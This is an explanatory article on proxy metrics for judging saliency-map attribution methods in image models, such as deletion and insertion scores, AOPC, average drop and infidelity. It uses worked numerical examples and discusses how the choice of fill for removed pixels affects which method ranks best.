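# Metrics for judging explanation methods in computer vision

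## What do these metrics try to measure?

In computer vision, an attribution method takes an image model and an image and produces a saliency map, a grid of numbers meant to show how much each pixel or small patch contributed to the model's output. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the image. A doctor might use one to check which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis, and a developer might use one to find out why a model fails. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and two of them can give quite different maps for the same model and image. There is usually no record of which pixels mattered, so researchers rank the methods with proxy metrics, which are computable scores that stand in for the unknown quality of the map.

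### Scores, probabilities and maps

Most work on these metrics concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For each class the network first computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If S(c) is the logit of class c, its probability is

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)),

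where the sum runs over all the classes k. A saliency map explains the output for one class only, the target class. Usually that is the class with the highest probability, but it does not have to be.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents its attribution method using a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. VGG-16, a standard classifier of the time, gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" rather less. For the same picture and network, the bright part of the map lies on the dog when the target class is "boxer" and on the cat when it is "tiger cat".

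It matters whether a metric tracks a class's logit or its probability. Suppose there are only two classes, with logits 3 and 1. The first class then has a probability of 0.88. If a change to the image raises the second logit to 3, the first class's probability drops to 0.50, although its logit is still 3. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit when they generated images to represent a class, since a probability can rise merely because the other classes' logits fall. Deletion and insertion scores, two of the best-known metrics, still track the probability.

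Vision researchers also use the word "saliency" for a different task, predicting where people look. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight metrics for that task on 300 photographs, for which an eye tracker had recorded the gaze of 39 viewers. The recorded gaze serves as the right answer for that task, but not for a map of what drove a classifier, which doesn't predict where people look. The shared vocabulary can be confusing, since "IG" stands for Information Gain in gaze prediction and Integrated Gradients in work on explanation methods.

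### Four families of attribution method

Gradient methods measure how much the target output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel and kept the largest absolute value over the three colour channels. That derivative can be zero where the output has levelled off. To address this, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline image (often plain black) to the real one and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The resulting values add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images. *SmoothGrad* (2017) takes a simpler approach to noisy maps and averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.

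Class activation mapping works on the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids (14 by 14 cells in VGG-16) that each respond to some visual feature. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the target logit over that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is blurry when stretched to the size of the image, but it still separates cat from dog.

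Perturbation methods alter the image and measure how the model's output changes. Occlusion, which appeared in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one region at a time. LIME hides random sets of regions and fits a simple additive model to the resulting outputs. RISE applies many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 explanation methods that simulate removing parts of the input.

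Attention-based methods are for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compute attention weights at each layer for how strongly each patch draws on the others. Attention rollout multiplies these weights through the layers to trace the output back to the patches. AttnLRP passes the output score backwards through the whole network, including the attention layers, and divides it among the inputs at each step.

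### Why the right answer is missing

Anyone with a trained network's file can read every weight, but the weights do not determine how much credit each pixel deserves. Even in a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, a pixel's credit could be defined as its weight or as its weight times its value. A deep network allows many more definitions because the pixels act in combination.

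Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each switch adds. Whichever input is switched second produces the whole rise, so each gets one half. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and neither contains an error. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that a preference for either is somewhat subjective.

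With a real image, the same problem has far more unknowns. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 importance values, and the network supplies only one output to constrain them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this leaves infinitely many solutions. A method arrives at a single map by adding assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method does this. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means unrelated orders. The choice of method therefore often changes the explanation a good deal, and somebody has to decide which method to use.

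### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map can be judged on faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on, and on plausibility, which is how well it matches what a person would expect or has annotated. Researchers usually trace this distinction to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, as *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness strictly for saliency maps, requiring a map to pick out all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. This leaves open what counts as influence, so some critics regard faithfulness as incompletely specified.

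Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a classifier can do well by recognising grass. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on the standard test images but fails elsewhere. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gives a well-known example. An image-recognition system labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach did not include "cow".

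One map for the pasture picture might highlight the cow, and another the grass. Nearly everyone would prefer the first. But if the classifier relied on the grass, the second map is the faithful one, and it is also more useful because the developer can use it to find the problem before the classifier is given a cow on a beach. If the classifier relied on the cow, the first map is both plausible and faithful. If it used both, both maps are wrong. The beach picture is evidence that the background matters to the classifier, but it can't settle which case applies because it doesn't show how much the background mattered in any one photograph.

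Shortcuts of this kind are common enough to worry about. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on just eight background pixels from each image in PlantVillage, a collection of plant images. The model reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

Selvaraju and colleagues found a case where implausible maps were useful. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The classifier had reached 82% accuracy in testing. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, the retrained classifier reached 90% on a more balanced test. This improvement independently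 supports what the maps had suggested, that the original classifier relied on faces and hairstyles. A metric that rewards maps for highlighting the evidence an annotator expects, such as a stethoscope, would have given low scores to the maps that helped the researchers find this bias.

Training a model to produce more plausible explanation maps does not reliably stop it from using shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined explanation-guided learning, which uses explanations to help train the classifier, with a shortcut that the researchers controlled. A model could produce more plausible maps without relying less on the shortcut, and could behave better without producing more plausible maps.

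### Why looking at the maps is not enough

Many attribution methods owe their early success to how their maps look. *SmoothGrad*, for example, recommends its averaging step partly because it makes maps more visually coherent. But a map can look coherent without having any connection to the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for the image classifier Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image. Some of the pictures were strikingly similar, even though an edge detector involves no trained model and so cannot explain one. A viewer who already knows that the photograph shows a bird sees the outline of a bird and takes it as the reason for the label. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias. The maps most like the edge detector's output came from Guided Backpropagation,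 a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and from its variants. These maps hardly changed even when the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones.

Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why edges appear. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on which units around that pixel are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout an evenly coloured area, so the gradient is too. Both change at an edge, so even a random filter can trace an object's outline. They suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

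An edge-like map may still be faithful, since a classifier may well use the outline of the bird, but a viewer can't tell by eye whether the classifier did. Attractive maps can also be less informative. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps for photographs with two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 53.33% of the time with Deconvolution, an older gradient method, and 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, which the researchers considered better looking.

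### What a proxy compares the map with

If visual inspection is not enough to judge a map, the map must be compared with something else. The proxy metrics differ mainly in what they compare it with: the model's response to changed inputs, a human annotation, or an answer that the experimenter planted.

Deletion and insertion scores track the class probability as pixels are removed or restored in the order the saliency map ranks them. If the map is faithful, the top-ranked pixels should change the output most. AOPC, the average fall in the output during stepwise removal, uses the same reasoning, and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) groups all three as faithfulness metrics. Their great advantage is that they test the map against the model's own response. However, an image with missing pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output can drop because the image is strange rather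 than because the evidence is gone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated errors caused by the altered images, the model and the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead.

An early test of this type shows how much the result depends on the reference used. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the classifier's score changed, and correlated those changes with the maps of several methods. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than Guided Backpropagation because its rank correlation was higher, at 0.254 compared with 0.168. That order may be right, but the reference was itself the output of an attribution method, occlusion, and even Grad-CAM matched it only weakly.

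Human annotations are easier to work with because they don't require altering the image. The pointing game counts how often a map's highest point falls on the annotated object, and its energy-based version measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object. These scores directly measure plausibility, a term that *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses for the agreement between heatmaps and marked lesions. Treating such a score as a measure of faithfulness assumes that the model relied on the annotated object, which the cow classifier puts in doubt. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives the example of a brain tumour dataset in which models can predict the type of tumour from information outside it. A map confined to the tumour could therefore omit some of the information the model used.

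In a planted-answer test, the experimenter designs the task so that they know in advance which pixels matter, for instance by adding a mark to the training images that alone predicts the label. They then check whether the explanation map highlights those pixels. It is hard to make sure that the model relies on the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, which most people would do by shape. In the training images, however, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions. This showed only when the network was tested on images with the shapes in new places. An evaluator who assumed that the network used shape would have penalised a faithful map. Even when the model does use the planted feature, the test only provides a right answer for a network made for the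 purpose, and we must still assume that a method that succeeds there will succeed on a network trained on ordinary photographs.

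## How are deletion and insertion scores computed?

To compute a deletion or insertion score, an evaluator removes or restores pixels in steps, runs the model again after each step, plots the outputs as a curve and takes the area under it. The names date from 2018, but researchers had used the basic procedure since 2015.

### Pixel flipping

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the attribution method that AttnLRP later extended to transformers. They checked LRP's maps on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Almost every MNIST pixel is either black or white, and they coded white as −1 and black as 1, so multiplying a pixel's value by −1 flips it to the opposite colour.

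They tried this on about 2,000 images of threes and fours. When they flipped the pixels with the highest map values first, the network's output for the correct digit fell steeply. When they started with pixels whose map values were close to zero, it fell very slowly. The map had separated pixels that strongly affected the output from pixels that hardly affected it.

In another run, Bach and colleagues flipped only high-valued pixels outside the digit's strokes. The output for the correct digit again fell fast, and threes turned into eights. The blank space on the left of a three is evidence that the digit is not an eight, so a map that highlights this space can be correct. They therefore decided against scoring maps by how well they matched the digit's shape. They also warned that photographs might need a different removal method for each category, since a grey box hides a flower but not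 a grey road or a koala's fur.

### Region perturbation and AOPC

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the test to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. All five had also worked on LRP. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colour values. They counted a square as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the output, so that the result would not depend on one specialised way of removing information.

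They called the order of removal "most relevant first", or MoRF, and summarised the curve by the area over it, the AOPC. For one image,

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)],

where x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k squares have been replaced, f is the model's output for the target class, and the sum runs from k = 0 to k = L, the last step. The reported figure is the average over all the test images. A higher AOPC is better, because the output should fall quickly if the map puts the important squares first.

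Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and replaced the first 100 squares, which covered 15.7% of each image. They stopped there because they did not care how a map ordered the irrelevant regions. They compared LRP with plain gradients, Deconvolution and a random order of squares, and LRP obtained the highest AOPC on all three datasets. On SUN397, whose scenes come from a different source than the classifier's training pictures, the gradient maps ranked last of the three methods and did worse than the random order, which a comparison of the methods alone would not have shown.

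### The two RISE algorithms

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the scores their present names and form in *RISE*, a paper mainly about the attribution method of the same name. To evaluate the method, they followed the removal curve until no pixels were left and added a second curve for inserting pixels instead of removing them.

The deletion score takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the image and record the probability of the target class.
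2. Take the next N pixels in the map's order, starting with the most important, and set them to 0.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the probability again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is 0.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A low deletion score is good. The insertion score starts from the other end, and a high score is good:

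1. Blur the image heavily and record the probability for the blurred copy.
2. Take the next N pixels in the map's order and give them back their original values.
3. Run the model and record the probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the original image is back.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels restored, and compute the area under the curve.

The printed pseudocode for insertion runs the model on the original image in the first step. This must be a mistake, because the curve would then start at the value it should end on.

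Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion because pixels restored on a plain canvas form a region with a sharp outline, which can itself be evidence for some class. Their example is an oval region that the classifier classifies as a balloon. Blurring the canvas reduces this problem. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value because they wanted each removal to affect the classifier as quickly as possible, and a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

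This constant, 0, is black in raw pixel values, but it is the mean colour for the many classifiers that take images with the mean colour already subtracted. The common description of it as black is therefore not always right. *Helper Functions*, part of an online catalogue of explanation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists Petsiuk's work among those that fill with a fixed value such as the mean. Reports of deletion scores should state the actual fill, especially because a different fill can change which method scores best.

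### A worked example with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches, A, B, C and D, and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. Map 1 ranks the patches in alphabetical order, and Map 2 ranks them in reverse. The evaluator removes one patch at a time, replacing each with the same fill.

| Order of removal | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All removed | Deletion score | AOPC |
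|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 (A, B, C, D) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.265 | 0.596 |
| Reverse (D, C, B, A) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.6275 | 0.306 |

To get the area for Map 1, join neighbouring points with straight lines and average the heights of the four strips:

(0.65 + 0.275 + 0.10 + 0.035) / 4 = 0.265.

For the AOPC, take the fall from 0.90 at each of the five points and average:

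(0 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.88) / 5 = 0.596.

Map 1 is better on both scores. Every map for this image starts at 0.90 and ends at 0.02, so two maps can differ only at the points in between. Both scores depend on the sum of those points, and a larger sum always means a higher deletion score and a lower AOPC. The two scores must therefore rank the maps identically if the evaluator uses the same fill and steps and removes everything. They can disagree if the evaluator stops early, as Samek and colleagues did, because the last point then varies from map to map and the two formulas weight it differently.

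The table also gives the insertion score for Map 1 if insertion starts from the same fill as deletion instead of a blur. Restoring A, then B, then C, then D gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90. This is the second row in reverse, so the insertion score is 0.6275. DFKI states the general rule that adding the most relevant pixels first is equivalent to deleting the least relevant first (LeRF). Insertion therefore tests whether the low-ranked patches can be removed without lowering the probability much. In RISE the equivalence is only approximate, because deletion uses a constant fill and insertion starts from a blur.

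A map can do well on one metric and poorly on the other when an image has more evidence than the classifier needs. In a photograph of two dogs, restoring one dog may bring the probability of "dog" close to its full value, while deleting one may hardly lower it. A map that ranks all of one dog above the other would then do well on insertion and poorly on deletion.

### RISE's results and its case against human judges

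Petsiuk and colleagues computed both scores for two classifiers on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The sliding window in their comparison is a form of occlusion.

| Attribution method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
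| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE has the best score in every column, but it needed 8,000 runs of ResNet-50 for each map. Its deletion score on that network varied by only about 0.0005 over three repetitions, so the random choice of masks does not explain its lead. RISE may have an advantage because it finds important pixels by dimming parts of the image to zero and recording the probability, which is close to what the deletion test does. The shared zero fill does not fully explain its lead, however, because RISE also leads on insertion, where the fill is a blur. The table has no row for random maps, so it is hard to tell how good a deletion score of 0.12 is.

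Insertion scores are better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, while every method's deletion score is worse. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet-50 and attribute this to its being the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. A classifier that stays confident when much of the image is missing will have more area under both curves, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score. Each score therefore depends partly on the classifier, not only on the map.

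The paper argues for these scores mainly because they don't depend on human expectations. As in the cow-on-grass example, a classifier may recognize a car by the road, and a map that correctly highlights the road would then score badly against a box drawn around the car. Petsiuk and colleagues consider it fairer to use only the classifier, and less work because nobody has to draw boxes. They also report pointing game results for completeness.

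The evaluator's choice of how many steps to use and how much of the image to remove may change the score drastically, according to the documentation of an explanation toolkit from DEEL, a research project on dependable machine learning. The documentation also advises against taking absolute values before ranking the pixels when a map contains negative numbers, because pixels that count against the class would then move up the ranking.

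### Metrics that use more than the order

Deletion, insertion and AOPC use a map only to rank pixels, while several related metrics also use its values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts such metrics by the claim each one tests. AOPC tests whether the output falls when the top-ranked features are removed, and insertion tests whether those features are enough to support a high output. Faithfulness correlation and infidelity test whether the map's values match the changes in the output.

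Average drop comes from *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a variant of Grad-CAM. The evaluator multiplies the image by the map, so that bright areas of the map stay visible and dark areas fade out, and runs the model once on the result. If Y is the probability for the full image and O the probability for the masked one, then

average drop = (100 / N) · Σ max(0, Y − O) / Y,

where the sum runs over N images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a drop of 50%, and lower is better. An image on which the probability rises counts as zero here. A companion score, increase in confidence, is the percentage of images on which it rises.

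The deletion and insertion curves cover every amount of visible image, but average drop uses a single masked image, so it depends on how much the map leaves visible as well as which parts it ranks highest. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 36.84%, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM, and increased confidence on 17.05% of images, compared with 13.42%. On PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ again had a lower average drop, but Grad-CAM increased confidence on more images, at 21.43% compared with 18.96%. The paper nevertheless presents the results on both datasets as support for Grad-CAM++.

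Average drop has a serious flaw, because a map that is bright everywhere leaves the image unchanged and so causes no drop. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) compared a decoy of this kind, Fake-CAM, with real methods. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best real method. Fake-CAM also raised the model's confidence on 45.51% of images, compared with 24.75% for Score-CAM. A low average drop is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation unless the evaluator also checks how much of the image the map leaves visible.

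To compute faithfulness correlation, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, choose many random subsets of pixels of a fixed size and replace the pixels in each subset with baseline values. For every subset, they add up the map's values and record the fall in the model's output. The score is the correlation between the sums and the falls. A high score requires the map's values to be roughly proportional to the pixels' effects, which the deletion and insertion curves do not require. There are too many possible subsets to test them all, so the evaluator has to sample, and Bhatt and colleagues concede that the estimate may be inaccurate.

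Infidelity is stricter still. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

INFD = E[(Σ IᵢΦᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

I is a random change to the image, Iᵢ is the amount by which it changes pixel i, and Φᵢ is the map's value for that pixel. The first sum is the fall in output that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. E is the average over many random changes. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score requires the map to predict each fall exactly.

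In the four-patch image, removing A alone lowers the probability by 0.50, and removing D alone lowers it by 0.05. Suppose B alone lowers it by 0.20 and C alone by 0.10. The following maps all rank the patches in the same order. For simplicity, the evaluator removes one patch at a time for the last two metrics and counts each removal as a change of 1.

| Map values for A, B, C, D | Deletion score | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
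|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.265 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.265 | 1.00 | 6.13 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.05 | 0.265 | 0.57 | 0.057 |

The second map has the right proportions on the wrong scale, and only infidelity penalises it. The third map makes B and C look almost as important as A, which lowers the correlation but increases infidelity only slightly. Whether the scale should count depends on what the map is for, since making every value ten times too large doesn't matter to someone who only views it as a heatmap.

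Infidelity also depends heavily on the kind of change the evaluator chooses, and this choice largely determines which map scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that, for vanishingly small changes to single pixels, the best possible map is the plain gradient. For one way of switching off random groups of pixels, the best map, once multiplied by the input, consists of Shapley values. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove whole squares, because the content of a scattered missing pixel can mostly be inferred from its neighbours. The same objection applies to faithfulness correlation when its random subsets consist of single pixels.

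Their ImageNet results are a further reason for caution, because Guided Backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, better than the 0.24 of Integrated Gradients, even though Adebayo and colleagues had found that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change when the network's weights are random. A map optimised directly for low infidelity under square removals reached 0.04, as one would expect.

### Deletion and insertion in 2026

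Researchers still use the two curves, including for models that do more than classify. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked eight attribution methods, including their own, VTRACE, by RISE's insertion and deletion scores, following the evaluation used for FlashTrace, another 2026 attribution method. They tested the methods on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, two families of vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and write out their reasoning and an answer. They also reported MAS, a 2024 variant of the curves that takes account of the map's values.

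A written response has no single class probability, so the evaluator must track another output. Yuan and colleagues keep the model's original response fixed and compute how likely the model is to produce it from the altered input. They take the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the result is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. One version of the test removes or restores only image patches, and the other ranks image patches and the words of the question together.

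On six visual reasoning benchmarks, VTRACE had the best scores in both versions. On MMStar, with image patches only, it reached 0.600 for insertion and 0.352 for deletion, compared with 0.563 and 0.384 for the runner-up, AttnLRP. These deletion scores are about three times as high as those in RISE's table, but this does not mean the maps are worse. The model still has the question and all the earlier tokens of the response when it predicts each token, so it can predict much of the text without the picture.

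VTRACE also has a step that resembles the test. To balance picture against text, it masks all the tokens of one kind, measures how much less likely the response becomes, and rescales the map accordingly. When Yuan and colleagues left this step out, the average deletion score for picture and text together rose from 0.187 to 0.200, and the insertion score fell from 0.610 to 0.602. The step therefore accounts for only a small part of VTRACE's lead.

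## What do deletion and insertion reward besides faithfulness?

One map can get a better deletion or insertion score than another without being more faithful. The fill chosen for missing pixels may suit the method that produced the map, or the method may have optimised the score directly. Two maps can also get identical scores while giving a viewer quite different impressions.

### Only the order of the pixels counts

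Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, showed that maps that look different can have the same deletion and insertion scores. They used a bird photograph and a map from Score-CAM, a variant of class activation mapping, then multiplied every value in the map by a constant and applied the softmax function. Larger constants shrank the bright area towards a small spot but did not change the order of the pixels, so the scores stayed the same. A viewer might conclude from one version that the classifier used the whole bird, and from another that it used only a small part.

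Gomez and colleagues proposed the deletion correlation to take the map's values into account. The evaluator removes areas in the map's order, as in an ordinary deletion test, but records how far the output falls at each step. The score is the correlation between these falls and the map's values for the removed areas. The insertion correlation compares the map's values with the rises in output as the evaluator restores areas of a blurred image.

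In the earlier four-patch example, removing A, B, C and D in turn lowered the probability by 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.03. A map with the values 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 has a deletion correlation of 0.99. A map with the values 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.05 has a correlation of only 0.64, but both maps have a deletion score of 0.265. Deletion correlation is close to Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation, except that each drop in probability here depends on what the evaluator has already removed.

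On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species, five attribution methods had deletion correlations between 0.32 and 0.57, with RISE the highest. Their insertion correlations were all slightly below zero. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the maps' values reflect the effect of restoring an area no better than random values would. Another possible reason is that the classifier needs several parts of a bird to recognise the species, so the first areas restored would add little, however important they are.

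The magnitude-aligned score (MAS) also takes the map's values into account. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects a ranking of four methods, compared on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a vision transformer. AHA, the paper's own method, trains a network to produce maps. MDA searches for a good map separately for each image, while TIS and ViT-CX are perturbation methods. The table gives insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

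| Method | Order only | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.174 |

AHA leads on metrics that use only the order, and MDA leads on metrics that also use the values. This fits how the methods work, since AHA trains on the order-based scores, while MDA optimises both the order and the values.

### The fill can decide the winner

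A model with two pixels shows how the baseline affects the result. Let the output be f = 2a + b, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, so the output for the intact image is 1.9. The evaluator removes one pixel, then the other, and computes the area under the curve as before.

| Fill | Removed first | Outputs | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | a | 1.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.925 |
| Black (0) | b | 1.9, 1.0, 0 | 0.975 |
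| Grey (0.5) | a | 1.9, 1.9, 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Grey (0.5) | b | 1.9, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.6 |

The map that ranks pixel a first scores better with a black fill, but the map that ranks pixel b first scores better with a grey fill, because pixel a is already grey and replacing it changes nothing. Both results are correct, because a pixel's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the fill, and so depends on the fill chosen.

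In a linear model, ranking pixels by their weight times the difference between their value and the fill value always gives the lowest deletion score. Integrated Gradients produces this ranking if its baseline image has the same colour as the fill, and so does occlusion if it covers pixels with that colour. The evaluator's choice of fill can therefore determine which method wins, perhaps unintentionally.

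In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) show that, with a black fill, occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input are all optimal for any linear model. This holds for positive and negative weights alike, provided the maps keep their signs.

Their second result concerns a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. They conclude in the appendix that the plain gradient, again with its sign, gives the lowest deletion score, but its order gives the highest possible score and the reverse order gives the lowest. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a large positive weight raises the output. In the two-pixel model, the gradient ranks a first. Changing a first takes the average output from 1.9 to 2.9 and then 3.4, for a score of 2.775. Changing b first gives 2.525, a lower and therefore better score.

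Their wider point holds despite the mistake. The best order depends only on the weights when noise is added to the pixels, but it also depends on the pixel values when the pixels are replaced with black. However, the proposition doesn't describe the noise fills in their experiments, because those replace the pixel instead of adding to it. In a linear model, replacing a pixel with noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as a grey fill of 0.5.

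### Eleven fills on real networks

Picard and colleagues also tested how much the fill matters for networks used in practice. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and studied the two scores using 11 fills on 14,000 maps. Some fills were constants, such as black and the dataset's mean colour. Others were random noise, pixels shuffled within the image, and versions of the image with scrambled spatial frequencies.

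The deletion ranking changed so much with the fill that Picard and colleagues consider the score unreliable for comparing methods. The insertion ranking was much steadier. When they repeated the test on a vision transformer with nine fills and 6,000 maps, deletion was as unstable as before, and insertion depended more on the fill than it had on ResNet-50. They suggest that the transformer's architecture and the altered images used in its training explain the difference.

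The choice of fill does not always change the ranking this much. Schinagl and colleagues scored nine methods, plus a refined version of their own, on a vision transformer with three fills: black, the mean colour and a blur. Only LeGrad and Transition Attention, in the middle of the deletion ranking, changed places. Two of these fills are also among Picard and colleagues' eleven, so the disagreement they found may come mostly from the more unusual fills, or from methods whose scores are close together.

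The fill changes the scores even when the ranking is stable. AHA's score rose from 0.120 with black to 0.162 with a blur, and that difference of 0.042 is larger than the gap between AHA and seven of its eight rivals with black. Schinagl and colleagues average over the three fills in their main results, which makes it harder for one convenient fill to decide the winner, but the average still depends on which fills are included.

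### Where the two scores earn their area

Picard and colleagues argue against preferring insertion for its steadier ranking. To support this, they measure how unusual the altered image is at each step by comparing the network's internal features for it with those for the most similar training image. If the distance is large, they count the altered image as out-of-distribution.

About 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the area under the deletion curve came from images still close to the training data. Deletion starts with a real photograph, and the class probability is usually high only while little is missing. Insertion starts with an image made up of fill, and its curve gains much of its area while a large part of the photograph is still absent.

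Picard and colleagues infer that insertion rewards maps that make the image resemble the classifier's training data in as few steps as possible, and that this is why the choice of fill hardly affects the ranking of methods. If they are right, the ranking's stability is a poor reason to trust it. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't test it separately, and a stable ranking could also reflect real differences between the methods.

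Gomez and colleagues found a similar shift in their bird classifier. When they projected its internal features onto a plane, images with 40% of their area blacked out already lay apart from the unaltered ones. Blurred images also shifted, but less, probably because blurring keeps the broad shapes and colours.

The fill itself can also be evidence for a class. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 images that contained only fill, it confidently predicted some class for most of the eight fills they tried. The last point of a deletion curve and the first point of an insertion curve therefore don't always show the classifier's output without evidence.

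An ideal fill would remove the information and keep the image close to the training data. None of the standard fills did both. The fills that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data, while those that kept the images close to it left more information in place.

### A fill made for one model

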